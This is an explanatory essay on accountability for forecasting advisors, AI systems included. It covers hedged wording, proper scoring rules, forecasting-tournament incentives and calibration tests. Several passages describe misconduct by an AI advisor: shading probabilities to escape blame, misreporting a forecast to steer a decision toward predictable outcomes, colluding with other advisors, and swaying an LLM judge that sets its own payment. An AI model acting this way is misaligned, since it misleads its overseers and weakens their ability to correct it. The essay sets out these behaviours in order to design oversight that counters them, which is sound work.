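# Holding AI advisors accountable when their stated uncertainty excuses each failure

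## What a hedge is and why it can excuse a failure

An advisor is a person or an AI system that gives forecasts or recommendations that someone else acts on. An overseer judges the advisor and can reward, correct, retrain or replace it. Because the future is uncertain, advisors hedge by choosing a wording or a number that lowers their commitment to a claim. A hedge may be honest, or it may be a way to ensure that no outcome ever counts against the advisor. An overseer usually cannot tell which from one failed piece of advice.

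Suppose a company asks an AI advisor about a plan to move its warehouse, and the advisor puts the chance of success at 70%. The company goes ahead and the plan fails. When the company asks what went wrong, the advisor replies that events with a 30% chance do happen.

If the advisor studied the plan and its best estimate really was 70%, that reply is sound. About three in ten such plans should fail, and if none ever did, the advisor's estimates would be too low. But the advisor could give the same reply if it had done no research and said 70% because the figure sounds encouraging while allowing for failure, or if its analysis pointed to 95% and it lowered the figure to be safe. The reply would then excuse idleness or a misreport. The company sees only the estimate and the failure, which are the same in all three cases. Failure may be somewhat more likely when the advisor did no research, but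 events with a 30% chance are common enough that one failure does little to show which case occurred.

Honest uncertainty is the doubt an advisor still has after doing the work and reports as it is. Strategic hedging is overstating that doubt, or describing it more vaguely than the advisor could, because of how someone will judge the advice. Either can take the form of vague words, an adjusted number or a refusal to answer.

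### Vague words, shaded numbers and refusals

In early 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, evaluated an early version of the CIA plan for what became the Bay of Pigs invasion, in which Cuban exiles landed that April to try to overthrow Fidel Castro. Their report, the *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, gave the plan "a fair chance of ultimate success" and added that even a partial result could contribute to Castro's eventual fall. The Chiefs called the prospects for the initial landing favourable, said final success would depend on a popular uprising or follow-on forces, and admitted that their view of the exiles' fighting quality rested on second- and third-hand reports. After the invasion collapsed, they would have had to take back little of that conclusion.

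The Chiefs had agreed among themselves on odds of about 30%, according to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018). Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, expected readers to take "fair" as "not too good", but President Kennedy took it as favourable. *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) describes how others read the phrase. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara recalled taking it as a warning, the Marine commandant David Shoup thought the plan should have worked, and supporters of the invasion quoted it in their briefing papers. Friedman compares the advice to a Rorschach test. All of this testimony dates from after the failure, and the 30% figure may not be exact because it comes from what Gray told a historian some fifteen years later. Nothing in the testimony suggests that Gray was trying to protect himself, and the historian found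 him troubled that he had not insisted on numbers. A vague hedge can make it impossible to hold anyone responsible for a failure, even when the person who wrote it meant well.

Sherman Kent, who served on the board that oversaw the drafting of US national intelligence estimates, had encountered the same problem a decade earlier. A 1951 estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent (1964) recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had meant odds of about 65%, while the State Department's chief policy planner had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

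Ordinary hedging words are no more precise. In a class on forecasting, the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that people who hear "could" or "might" without context take them to mean anything from about 10% to about 85%, and he described such words as a pundit's "survival skill" (Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*). People disagree much more about some phrases than others. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* describes an online quiz taken by more than 5,000 people. The notes to the resulting data set, Kucharski's *CAPphrase* (2026), single out "might happen" as a phrase that people read very differently, whereas most readings of "highly unlikely" fall close together.

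Kent's remedy was a table that tied words to odds. "Probable" would mean 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" 93%, give or take 6. Colleagues he called the "poets" resisted because they liked phrases such as "may well", which suggest odds without stating them. Kent called that fudging. He lost the argument at the time, but such tables are now routine in US intelligence estimates, according to the CIA's review of *War and Chance*. Analysts don't always use them, however. Friedman and colleagues point out that the 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election included a guide to fourteen probability terms but used none of them in its key judgments.

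Vagueness makes forecasts less informative even when nobody is using it to avoid blame. Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 numerical forecasts that 1,832 people had made on 380 geopolitical questions in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They rounded the numbers into the broad bands that common verbal expressions allow and compared the accuracy before and after. The rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, which means the forecasters knew more than those expressions could convey.

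Stating a probability as a number removes the ambiguity, but the advisor still has a motive to hedge and can do so by shading the number. Shading means reporting a probability other than the one the advisor believes or, for an AI system, other than the one its own analysis supports. An advisor who believes 90% and says 60% will look less foolish if the event doesn't happen, and can still claim to have leaned the right way if it does. Advisors may also shade for public-spirited reasons. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe the intelligence analyst who thinks that missing a threat is far worse than raising a false alarm, and therefore inflates the probability of the threat. If nothing happens, the analyst can plead "I made the right mistake". It is hard to tell in such cases whether the analyst is protecting the country or a career. Overseers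 blamed US agencies for missing the September 11 attacks and then for overestimating Iraq's weapons programmes. In Tetlock's telling, analysts learned to avoid whichever error had last got them into trouble.

The search for Osama bin Laden shows how little a probability alone reveals about how someone arrived at it. In 2011 President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95%, the agency's deputy director said about 60%, and "red teams" assigned to argue the sceptical side went as low as 30 or 40%. The red teams may have believed their figures, or they may have given them because of their assignment. Friedman reports that Obama complained the exercise had produced more confusion. In Tetlock's version, Obama gave up and called it a coin flip, although the middle estimate was about 75%.

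Abstention is declining to answer at all, as in "I don't know". When Tetlock's team invited well-known pundits to enter forecasting tournaments, more than nine in ten declined, and some explained that they did not make predictions. Yet pundits' columns are full of warnings about what could happen. The roboticist Rodney Brooks described refusing for a different reason. People kept asking him what year computers would match human intelligence, and he would not answer because he considered the question ill-formed. By Tetlock's test, a question is well formed if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant. The question put to Brooks fails this test, but tournament questions are written to pass it. An honest advisor may still decline to give odds on a well-formed question if the evidence is too thin to support any, and Kent wanted to reserve the bare word "possible" for exactly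 those cases. But the advisor should at least be able to say what evidence is missing.

### Two ways for the overseer to go wrong

Before the 2016 US election, most analysts gave Hillary Clinton between a 70% and a 95% chance of winning. When she lost, many people concluded that the forecasters had been wrong. In *Forecasting the Trumpocalypse*, Gardner calls it the "wrong-side-of-maybe fallacy" to treat a forecast as false because the event fell on the other side of 50%. Gardner adds that the smaller the chance forecasters gave to what then happened, the more likely it is that they were mistaken. A forecast of 5% for the actual winner should worry an overseer more than one of 30%, but the result refutes neither. The former Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin told Gardner and Tetlock, who wrote *Superforecasting* together, that he almost had to pound the table to make senior officials grasp that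 an 80% chance of something happening leaves a 20% chance that it won't.

The 50% line also exaggerates tiny differences. An advisor who gave the warehouse plan 51% would be wrong and one who gave it 49% would be right, though their advice was practically the same. The line is still of some use over many forecasts. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* cites a finding that participants in the research programme behind those 888,328 forecasts were on the correct side of 50% on 75% of days on average, compared with 47% by chance. That is good evidence of the group's skill, but it does not make any single forecast right or wrong.

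The opposite error is to accept every failure as bad luck. Tetlock has collected the defences that make this easy. One is that the forecast almost came true. An expert might say, for example, that the Soviet Union would have survived if the men who attempted the 1991 coup had not been drunk. Another is that only the timing was wrong. This can be a dodge, but Tetlock gives a case that troubles him. In 1992 one expert predicted a war between Russia and Ukraine by 1997, with Crimea and the eastern provinces at stake. The forecast scored very badly, and then something close to it happened in 2014. An overseer who accepts these defences automatically will sometimes be fair to a good analyst, but will never identify a bad one.

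Both errors matter more when the overseer can change the advisor. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) defines accountability as a relationship in which one party can ask an agent for information, discuss it with the agent and impose sanctions. The purpose is to steer the agent's later behaviour, which for an AI system can include updating it. Over time, an overseer who punishes every miss or forgives every miss will favour an advisor that hedges, because the first policy gives it a reason to say "50%" or "could" and the second gives it no reason to do the research.

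### Excuses, justifications and what would support them

The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished two replies to an accusation. A justification denies that the act was wrong, and an excuse denies that the person was responsible for it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) defines an excuse slightly differently, as a reply that admits the fault but denies that the person is to blame for it. In the paper's example, a researcher's AI agent handles her mail and keeps declining students' requests for supervision. She could justify the pattern by showing that urgent work rightly came first. Or she could excuse it by admitting that her instructions should have treated those requests separately and showing that she could not reasonably have known about the gap. The paper is concerned with people who deploy AI agents, but the distinction applies equally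 well to an AI advisor's reply.

An advisor who says "thirty-percent events happen" is offering a justification, namely that the advice was good and the plan was unlucky. That holds only if 70% was a good estimate, and the reply contains no evidence that it was. To offer a real excuse, the advisor would have to admit that the estimate was wrong, for example by saying that the right figure was nearer 40% and that the company had withheld the accounts that would have shown it. In everyday speech people would call the first reply an excuse too, and they have a point when no evidence supports it. Baum and colleagues also distinguish blame from answerability, the duty to give one's reasons, which they hold applies even where nobody was at fault. An overseer who adopts that rule can ask how the advisor reached 70% without first showing that 70% was wrong.

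Asking that question is a form of process accountability, which judges advisors on how they reached a judgment. Outcome accountability judges them only on results, or on "getting it right", as Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) put it in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*. Tetlock and Mellers describe drawbacks of both. Holding analysts to results they could not control is unfair, and it encourages them to stay close to the consensus or fill their records with easy questions. Under process rules, analysts can end up following procedures by rote and putting their effort into looking rigorous. The US intelligence directive that Tetlock and Mellers quote makes properly caveating judgments a standard of good work, but a reviewer who checks only that the caveats are there will pass an advisor who hedges everything.

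The overseer also has to decide how much of the advisor's work to examine. A case review examines one piece of advice at a time, usually after it has failed. A track record covers all of an advisor's recorded forecasts and their outcomes, including the successes. Critics have condemned US intelligence agencies based on a handful of famous failures. Friedman and Zeckhauser observe in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that nobody could say whether this was unfair, because the agencies did not systematically measure their own accuracy. Tetlock makes a similar complaint about public debate. He notes that nobody knows the forecasting record of a columnist with regular access to the White House, while neutral judges have scored the answers of Bill Flack, a retired irrigation specialist in Nebraska, to hundreds of tournament questions.

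A track record can show whether an advisor is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often its claims come true. If the warehouse advisor is calibrated, about 70% of the plans it gave a 70% chance will have succeeded. But calibration alone does not show that the advisor did any work. If 70% of all the company's plans succeed, an advisor that says 70% every time will be perfectly calibrated without opening a file. Such an advisor lacks resolution, the extent to which forecasts separate the plans that succeed from those that fail. An advisor with good resolution would have given some plans 90% and others 30%, and the company could have dropped the second group before spending money on them. Proper scoring rules take both properties into account. They grade probabilities against outcomes so that an advisor gets its best expected score by reporting its probabilities honestly.

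## How scoring rules reward honesty and effort

Suppose the company with the warehouse plan stops arguing about single failures and grades every forecast by a formula it announced in advance. The most common formula is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower totals are better. An advisor that says 70% adds (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 to its total if the plan succeeds and 0.7² = 0.49 if it fails. The advisor can still blame a failure on bad luck, but the 0.49 counts either way.

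### Why an honest report has the lowest expected loss

Call the probability the advisor believes p and the one it reports q. The advisor expects the plan to succeed with probability p, so its expected Brier loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Both sides expand to p − 2pq + q². In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) describe the two terms on the right as a variance and a bias. The variance, p(1 − p), comes from the uncertainty of the event, and the advisor can't change it by reporting a different q. The bias, (q − p)², is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q equals p.

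An advisor that believes a plan has a 90% chance of success and says so expects a loss of 0.09. If it says 60% instead, its expected loss rises by 0.3² = 0.09, to 0.18. When a plan fails, the 60% forecast scores better, with a loss of 0.36 against 0.81. But nine plans in ten succeed, and on each of those the honest forecast loses 0.01 instead of 0.16, so the honest advisor has the lower average loss. An overseer who reviews forecasts only after failures never counts those successes, and so rewards advisors for understating their confidence.

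A small hedge adds little to the expected loss, because the formula squares the distance between the stated probability and what the advisor actually believes. An advisor who believes 90% but says 85% adds only 0.0025. If it has any other reason to sound less sure, such as fear of an angry client, it will probably hedge anyway.

The other standard rule is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q, the expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p, so the forecaster again does best by reporting honestly. If the sign is reversed to make the score a loss, reporting 60% instead of an honest 90% raises the expected loss from 0.33 to 0.55. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then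 happens suffers an infinite loss. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, thinks this is sometimes fitting, since a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome has nothing left to bet.

The two rules differ most for rare events. Reporting 5% with a belief of 1% adds 0.0016 to the expected Brier penalty, the same as reporting 54% with a belief of 50%. Under the logarithmic score, the first misreport adds about 0.025 and the second about 0.003. An overseer who relies on an advisor for warnings of unlikely disasters has good reason to prefer the logarithmic score, because the Brier score barely distinguishes 1% from 5%.

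Infinitely many other rules are proper. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces their general description to McCarthy's 1956 work on events with a finite number of possible outcomes. Under every proper rule, an honest forecaster's expected reward, plotted against the forecaster's belief, forms a convex curve, one that never bends downwards. If the belief is equally likely to move up or down by the same amount, the expected reward therefore rises on average or stays the same. So a forecaster rewarded by a proper rule never expects to lose by learning more, provided the learning takes no effort or money.

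### What the rule pays for research

Strictly proper scoring rules encourage forecasters to make careful and honest assessments, according to *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004). How much care they encourage depends on the stakes. Suppose an advisor's belief is 50% before it does any research, which gives it an expected Brier loss of 0.25. If research would move its belief to either 90% or 10%, its expected loss would fall by 0.16, to 0.09. If each point of loss costs the advisor $1,000, the research is worth doing as long as it costs less than $160.

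If the research would only move the belief to 60% or 40%, the expected loss falls from 0.25 to 0.24 and the work is worth $10. The gain under the Brier score is the variance of the beliefs the research might produce, so it shrinks with the square of the movement. An advisor that answers 50% may be reporting its belief honestly and may also have correctly calculated that the payment was too small to justify forming a better one.

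A proper scoring rule therefore ensures that the advisor reports what it knows, but doesn't determine how much effort it puts into finding out. In *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020) give the example of a forecaster predicting which of two advertisements a user will click. The forecaster can guess 50%, ask family members, or pay a crowd of test users. They model this as a coin of unknown bias, which the forecaster can flip as often as it likes, at a fixed price per flip, before stating the probability that the next flip lands heads. Under any proper rule, the forecaster honestly reports what it has learned from the flips, but the number of flips worth paying for depends on the rule.

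To compare rules, they first put them on a common scale, because doubling every payment keeps a rule proper but leads to more flips. They then derived an index that ranks rules by the error of the resulting forecasts when flips are cheap, and found the one rule that minimises it. A rule does well on the index if its reward curve bends sharply, because a small refinement of belief is then worth more. The expected error shrinks only with the fourth root of the price of a flip, so an overseer who wants to halve it must raise the stakes sixteenfold.

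In *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020), Li, Hartline and colleagues considered a simpler choice, in which the forecaster either does one piece of research or doesn't, and every score must lie between 0 and 1. They looked for the proper rule that gives the strongest incentive to do the research. When the forecaster starts from a belief of 50%, one such rule gives a score of 1 if the outcome lands on the side of 50% that the forecaster named and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who does no research expects to score 0.5, while one whose research leads to a forecast of 90% or 10% expects 0.9. That gain of 0.4 compares with 0.16 under the Brier score, so with $1,000 at stake the research is worth doing at any cost up to $400. Checking which side of 50% a forecast fell on is a poor way to judge a single forecast, but it gives the strongest incentive to do research when it is announced in advance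 as the rule for payment.

The cutoff between betting on failure and betting on success should be the probability of success the advisor starts from, which need not be 50%. If 70% of the company's plans succeed, a rule of the form described in *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) would offer the advisor a choice between $1,000 if the plan fails and about $429 if it succeeds. Without research, either bet pays $300 on average, so the advisor can do better only by learning more about the plan.

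These rules have a serious drawback for anyone who wants a usable probability. When the starting belief is 50%, reports of 51% and 99% earn the same reward. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a little of a strictly proper rule restores the incentive to report the exact number, but the incentive is weak because it comes entirely from the small part mixed in. The overseer also has to know the starting belief, and *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* shows that when an advisor learns gradually, the best rule changes over time.

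The Brier score compares better with other rules when the overseer knows less. Li and colleagues prove that its reward for effort can fall arbitrarily far short of the best rule's in a particular case. They also prove that no single rule chosen without knowing the starting belief can guarantee more than 32 times what the Brier score guarantees, a loose but finite bound. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) covers the case in between, such as a teacher who wants all her students to grade assignments carefully but knows only roughly what each would learn by trying. A company that hires one advisor for many kinds of question is usually closer to that teacher than to an overseer who knows every starting belief, so the Brier score with a high enough stake is a reasonable choice for it.

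### Separating the idle advisor from the one that shades

An average Brier score mixes up several faults. A formula usually credited to the meteorologist Allan Murphy separates them. Group the forecasts by the probability stated, and write N for the total number, f for the overall frequency of success, N_k for the number of forecasts in group k, q_k for the probability stated in that group and f_k for the frequency of success in it. As MacKay shows by expanding the squares, the average loss is

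f(1 − f) − (1/N) Σ N_k(f_k − f)² + (1/N) Σ N_k(q_k − f_k)².

The first part, uncertainty, depends only on the events. The second, resolution, lowers the loss as it increases. The third, reliability, measures miscalibration, so a lower number is better despite the name.

Suppose the company has considered 300 plans, of which 210 succeeded. Research could have sorted them into 200 plans with a 90% success rate and 100 with a 30% success rate.

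| Advisor | Forecasts | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does no research | 70% for every plan | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Does the research and reports it | 90% for 200 plans, 30% for 100 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Does the research and shades | 75% for 200 plans, 60% for 100 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.045 | 0.175 |

The idle advisor is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts are useless to the company. The shading advisor's forecasts are much more useful despite their poor calibration, because the company can correct them once it notices that plans rated 75% succeed nine times in ten and plans rated 60% succeed three times in ten. The correction recovers everything the research found. An overseer who praises calibration alone would still rank the idle advisor higher. If the shading advisor shades so far that it says 70% for both groups, the company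 can no longer correct its forecasts, because its record is then identical to the idle advisor's.

The uncertainty term also makes it unsafe to compare advisors who answered different questions. Someone who forecasts rain where it falls on half of all days starts from a loss of 0.25, compared with 0.09 where it falls on one day in ten. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different events. An overseer also needs enough forecasts for any of these averages to mean much.

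### How competitions teach forecasters to misreport

The proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes that the advisor wants to maximize its expected score, that someone else chose the questions, and that the forecast cannot affect the events it predicts. Forecasting competitions often break the first two conditions.

If only the top places win a prize, a forecaster has a better chance of winning with unusual forecasts than with accurate ones. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a tournament of five questions in which a forecaster who knew the true odds faced a field of 30. The forecaster finished in the top three 13.46% of the time when reporting honestly, 16.2% when distorting one answer, and 17.3% when distorting two. In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, some skilled forecasters took their forecast closest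 to 50% and changed it at random to 0% or 100%. They reached the top five most often. Skilled forecasters who reported honestly got there least often, behind even the unskilled ones, some of whom got lucky.

The same prize can also produce timid forecasts. MacKay was leading the York mathematics department's 2010 World Cup tournament with a few matches to go, and switched to much more cautious probabilities to protect the lead. These turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers' odds, which the colleague in second place had been copying all along. An overseer who keeps only the best of several advisors, or pays a bonus for scores above some cut-off, is running the same kind of contest, so advisors who are behind will exaggerate and those in front will hedge.

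MacKay proposes paying forecasters in proportion to their scores and collecting all forecasts before the first outcome is known. Collecting them early stops forecasters from reacting to the standings, but they can still gamble at the outset, as the simulated forecasters did, so proportional payment matters more. If the sponsor has a fixed prize, Sempere and Lawsen suggest a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets. They also found that distorting a single answer gives considerably less advantage in tournaments with about ten or more questions.

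A forecaster who can choose which questions to answer can improve their average score without getting any better at forecasting. Sempere and Lawsen prove that someone with an average Brier loss of 0.09 should skip every question whose true probability lies between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly, because the expected loss p(1 − p) on such a question exceeds 0.09. Any forecast between 30% and 70% will worsen the average whatever the outcome, since its smallest possible loss is more than 0.3² = 0.09. An advisor with a good record therefore has a reason to say "I don't know" about the plans on which the company most needs help.

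Adding up scores instead of averaging them, and measuring each against the crowd's, removes the incentive to skip questions but creates an incentive to copy the crowd. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster who submits the crowd's average on every question never does worse than the crowd's members do on average, and so gains points without knowing anything about the subject. They prefer to require an answer to every question, or to score a skipped question as a forecast of the crowd's median. An overseer with a single advisor could do something similar by choosing the questions and scoring each abstention as a forecast of the base rate. An advisor with nothing to add to the base rate could then say "I don't know" without lowering its score.

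Letting advisors choose what they are scored on does less harm when the reward measures how much they improved on what everybody already knew. Li and colleagues consider a student reviewing an assignment with many parts, only a few of which can be settled by studying it. Averaging the scores for all the parts makes the reward so small that the work is hardly worth doing. If the student can study everything and then pick the one part to be graded on, the reward for effort stays substantial. Picking an easy part brings little benefit, because the rule for each part rewards only movement away from the starting belief about it.

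Seemingly harmless changes to a proper rule can also stop it from rewarding honesty. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, averaged each forecaster's daily Brier scores over the time a question stayed open. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of a question that has a 10% chance of resolving "yes" within two weeks and will otherwise resolve "no" after a year. If the event happens early, the first two weeks determine the whole score, and if it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. The expected loss from forecasting q during those weeks is 0.1(1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × q². A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% therefore minimizes the expected loss by reporting about 74%.

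Weighting an early resolution by the fraction of the planned time that had passed fixes the flaw. The organisation behind the site told Sempere and Lawsen that it had reported the flaw to the US intelligence agency sponsoring its original tournament, and that other participants had voted against correcting it. Sempere and Lawsen guess that the flaw had little effect on the tournament's published findings. It could matter even if nobody cheated, because forecasters who treat their scores as feedback will gradually adopt whatever behaviour the formula rewards.

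### When the advisor has more at stake than the score

A score encourages honesty only to the extent that it matches what the advisor cares about. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) describes an analyst who earns 100 minus 100 times the Brier loss and believes a project has a 75% chance of success. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. A report of 50% pays 75 either way. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 50% to get the guaranteed payment, and the company won't learn what the analyst concluded from the research.

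If the overseer knows how much the advisor dislikes risk, it can adjust the payments so that the advisor's satisfaction, rather than the money, follows the proper rule. Usually it won't know. Liu and Saona show that, leaving aside reports of complete certainty, fixed payments that keep advisors honest at every level of risk aversion can reveal only which outcome the advisor thinks is more likely. The overseer can avoid this problem with a lottery, offering one prize of fixed size and using the score to set the chance of winning it. The analyst in the example has an 81.25% chance of winning by being honest and a 75% chance by saying 50%. Because there is only one prize, anyone who wants it prefers the higher chance, however cautious they are.

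Blame distorts reports even when the advisor is indifferent to risk. Suppose the company uses the Brier score but also reprimands the advisor after each failed plan, with a penalty equal to half the probability of success it stated. If the advisor believes the probability is p and states q, its expected loss is p(1 − p) + (q − p)² + (1 − p)q/2, which is lowest at q = p − (1 − p)/4. An advisor that believes 70% therefore does best to say 62.5%, so the reprimands undo the scoring rule's incentive for honesty.

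Sometimes the overseer cares more about one kind of error, as with the intelligence analyst who would much rather raise a false alarm than miss an attack. The overseer can write that preference into the rule so that the analyst has no need to inflate the forecast. MacKay gives a proper score for earthquake forecasters who report a probability q. They receive 1 − q whether or not there is a quake, plus ln q, a negative number, if there is one. If the forecaster believes the probability is p, the expected score is p ln q + 1 − q, which is highest at q = p. A forecaster who raises the reported probability from one in a million to one in ten loses about a tenth of the normal score every time nothing happens, but reduces the penalty if an earthquake comes from 13.8 to 2.3.

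### When the advice changes what happens next

Unlike a weather forecast, advice to a company can change the outcome it predicts, because the company acts on it. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a traffic forecaster who finds jams on Route A hard to predict. The forecaster can announce a terrible jam there to send everybody down the more predictable Route B, then earn a good score for Route B without being penalized for the false alarm about Route A.

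They also give a numerical example in which a decision-maker has two actions, one with a 50% chance of success and one with 25%, and takes whichever the advisor rates more likely to succeed. If the advisor is honest, the decision-maker takes the 50% action and the advisor expects a Brier loss of 0.25. If the advisor claims that the better action has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes the other one, and the advisor, having accurately forecast 25% for it, expects a loss of 0.19. The lie halves the chance of success but improves the advisor's expected score. The advisor's record also looks impeccable, because every forecast that anyone could check was correct. Reviewing the failures wouldn't expose the lie either, unless the reviewer re-examined the action that nobody took.

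Both this problem and the selective answering on forecasting sites come from the term p(1 − p). When the overseer sets the question and the forecast has no effect, the advisor can't change that term, so it doesn't affect the advisor's choices. But an advisor who can skip questions or influence the decision can lower it by favoring predictable events.

Some forecasts can make themselves false. If a prediction of many Covid-19 cases leads to social distancing that prevents them, there may be no single correct number to predict. The advisor can instead forecast how many cases to expect with distancing and how many without. Boeken and colleagues show that such conditional forecasts solve this part of the problem, provided the forecast affects the outcome only through the action taken. But conditional forecasts do not remove the incentive to steer the decision-maker. They also prove that ordinary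 proper scoring rules cannot guarantee honesty for every way a decision-maker might respond to a forecast.

Several repairs change what the advisor gains by steering. The most direct is to give the advisor a share in the result, plus a proper score for its forecast of the action taken. The score must be small enough that it never outweighs the difference between a good decision and a bad one. In the example above, if a success counts as 1 and the score adds 0.2 times one minus the Brier loss, the advisor expects 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65 from honesty and about 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41 from the lie. To set the size of the score, the overseer has to know roughly how much the actions differ in value. Even then, the advisor has no reason to be exact about the action it advises against, as long as it ranks that action lower.

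Another approach is to choose at random occasionally. If the company takes the lower-rated plan one time in ten and multiplies the score on those occasions by ten, with a matching adjustment for the other plan, the advisor's expected score no longer depends on which plan the company favours. The company will sometimes make a bad decision as a result, which it might accept for advertisements but not for warehouses. Boeken and colleagues propose a third method, for an action that produces several outcomes under the same forecast. The overseer estimates how unpredictable the action's outcomes were and subtracts that from the loss, leaving an estimate of (q − p)² alone. The advisor then gains nothing by steering towards predictable actions.

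Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, has several advisors forecast the same actions and scores them against one another so that the scores sum to zero. An advisor gains nothing by steering the company towards a predictable plan, because that makes the task easier for every advisor equally. In Hudson's experiments in a toy environment, training on this objective improved both the forecasts' accuracy and the decisions based on them, and could remove manipulation that the advisors had already learned. The drawback is that competing advisors have a reason to withhold what they know. Sempere and Lawsen found this among human forecasters, and one top-ten forecaster told them of commenting less over time for that reason. Advisors could also defeat Hudson's method by colluding.

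Scoring rules depend on a neutral judge of what happened. When the advice is a long report and a language model judges its quality, the report can sway the judge. In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) imagines a firm that wants to move a computer system and asks AI agents for plans and forecasts. A single call to a language model could read the reports, pick a provider, decide whether the job succeeded and set the payment. A provider that writes persuasively enough would then influence both the verdict on its own work and its payment. Hedged language makes this easier, because a vaguer forecast leaves more room to argue afterwards about what counted as success.

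Della Penna's solution is to let the advice influence the decision while basing each advisor's payment on evidence from outside its own report, such as hidden tests, system logs or a later audit. Some influence will usually leak through, and Della Penna calculates how much an overseer can tolerate. Honest advice remains the best policy if

γ > D + 2Lε,

where γ is what the advisor gains from honesty under a clean evaluation, D is its own interest in which decision the overseer takes, L is the most that the verdict can change its payment, and ε is how far its report can shift the probabilities of the possible verdicts. If the payment ranges from $0 to $100, the report can shift the chance of a favourable verdict by five percentage points, and the advisor has $5 riding on the decision itself, then honesty must be worth more than $15. Larger payments increase γ and L together, so an overseer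 can outbid an advisor's interest in the decision but cannot buy its way out of a judge that the advisor can sway. Sending a random share of cases to an independent judge does help, by reducing the leakage in proportion to the share.

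## What one failure can show and what a record can show

A good scoring rule gives every advisor a reason to be honest, but the overseer still has to judge whether a particular advisor has been honest, based on its successes and failures so far.

### How much one failure weighs

An advisor gives a plan a 90% chance of success and the plan fails. The overseer suspects that plans with this rating succeed only 70% of the time. The failure had a 10% chance of happening if the advisor is right and a 30% chance if the overseer is right. It therefore favours the overseer's suspicion by 3 to 1, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio.

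How much that should raise the overseer's suspicion depends on how plausible the suspicion was before the failure. If one advisor in ten is overconfident to this degree, the odds before the failure are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 9, or a 25% chance that the advisor is overconfident. An overseer who sacked advisors at this point would be wrong three times out of four.

Successes count as well. Each one favours the advisor by 9 to 7, and when cases are independent the ratios multiply, so a little over four successes cancel one failure. To see how quickly the evidence builds, it helps to add logarithms instead of multiplying ratios. If plans succeed with frequency p and the advisor says q, each case adds on average

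p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

to the evidence against the advisor. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.9 this is 0.154. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3.0, so the overseer needs about 20 cases on average. The same expression gives the gap in expected logarithmic score between reporting p and reporting q, which means an overseer who keeps logarithmic scores is already adding up this evidence.

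| Advisor says | Actual frequency | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Cases to reach 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 9 to 7 for the advisor | 3 to 1 against | about 20 |
| 80% | 90% | 9 to 8 against the advisor | 2 to 1 for | about 80 |
| 1% | 3% | 3 to 1 against the advisor | 99 to 97 for | about 230 |

An advisor playing it safe may say 80% when the true chance of success is 90%, and each failure then makes that advisor look better. Only a long run of successes exposes the understatement, because each success favors 90% over 80% by just 9 to 8. A larger understatement takes fewer cases to detect, about 13 if the advisor says 60% when the true chance is 90%.

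The overseer can check the ratio after every case without being unfair to an honest advisor. If 90% is correct, the next case multiplies the ratio by 0.9 × 7/9 + 0.1 × 3 = 1 on average, so the evidence against the advisor does not tend to grow. Ville's inequality (1939) then limits the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) uses this principle to build tests that let an overseer stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, with no sample size fixed in advance. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, do the same for comparing two forecasters, and point out that conventional significance tests generally don't allow stopping early in this way.

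An overseer who monitors 100 honest advisors this way should still expect to wrongly accuse up to five of them. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) shows that simple multiplication is also no longer safe when the advisor makes new forecasts before learning how the earlier ones turned out. Safe versions exist for that case, but they can need much more evidence.

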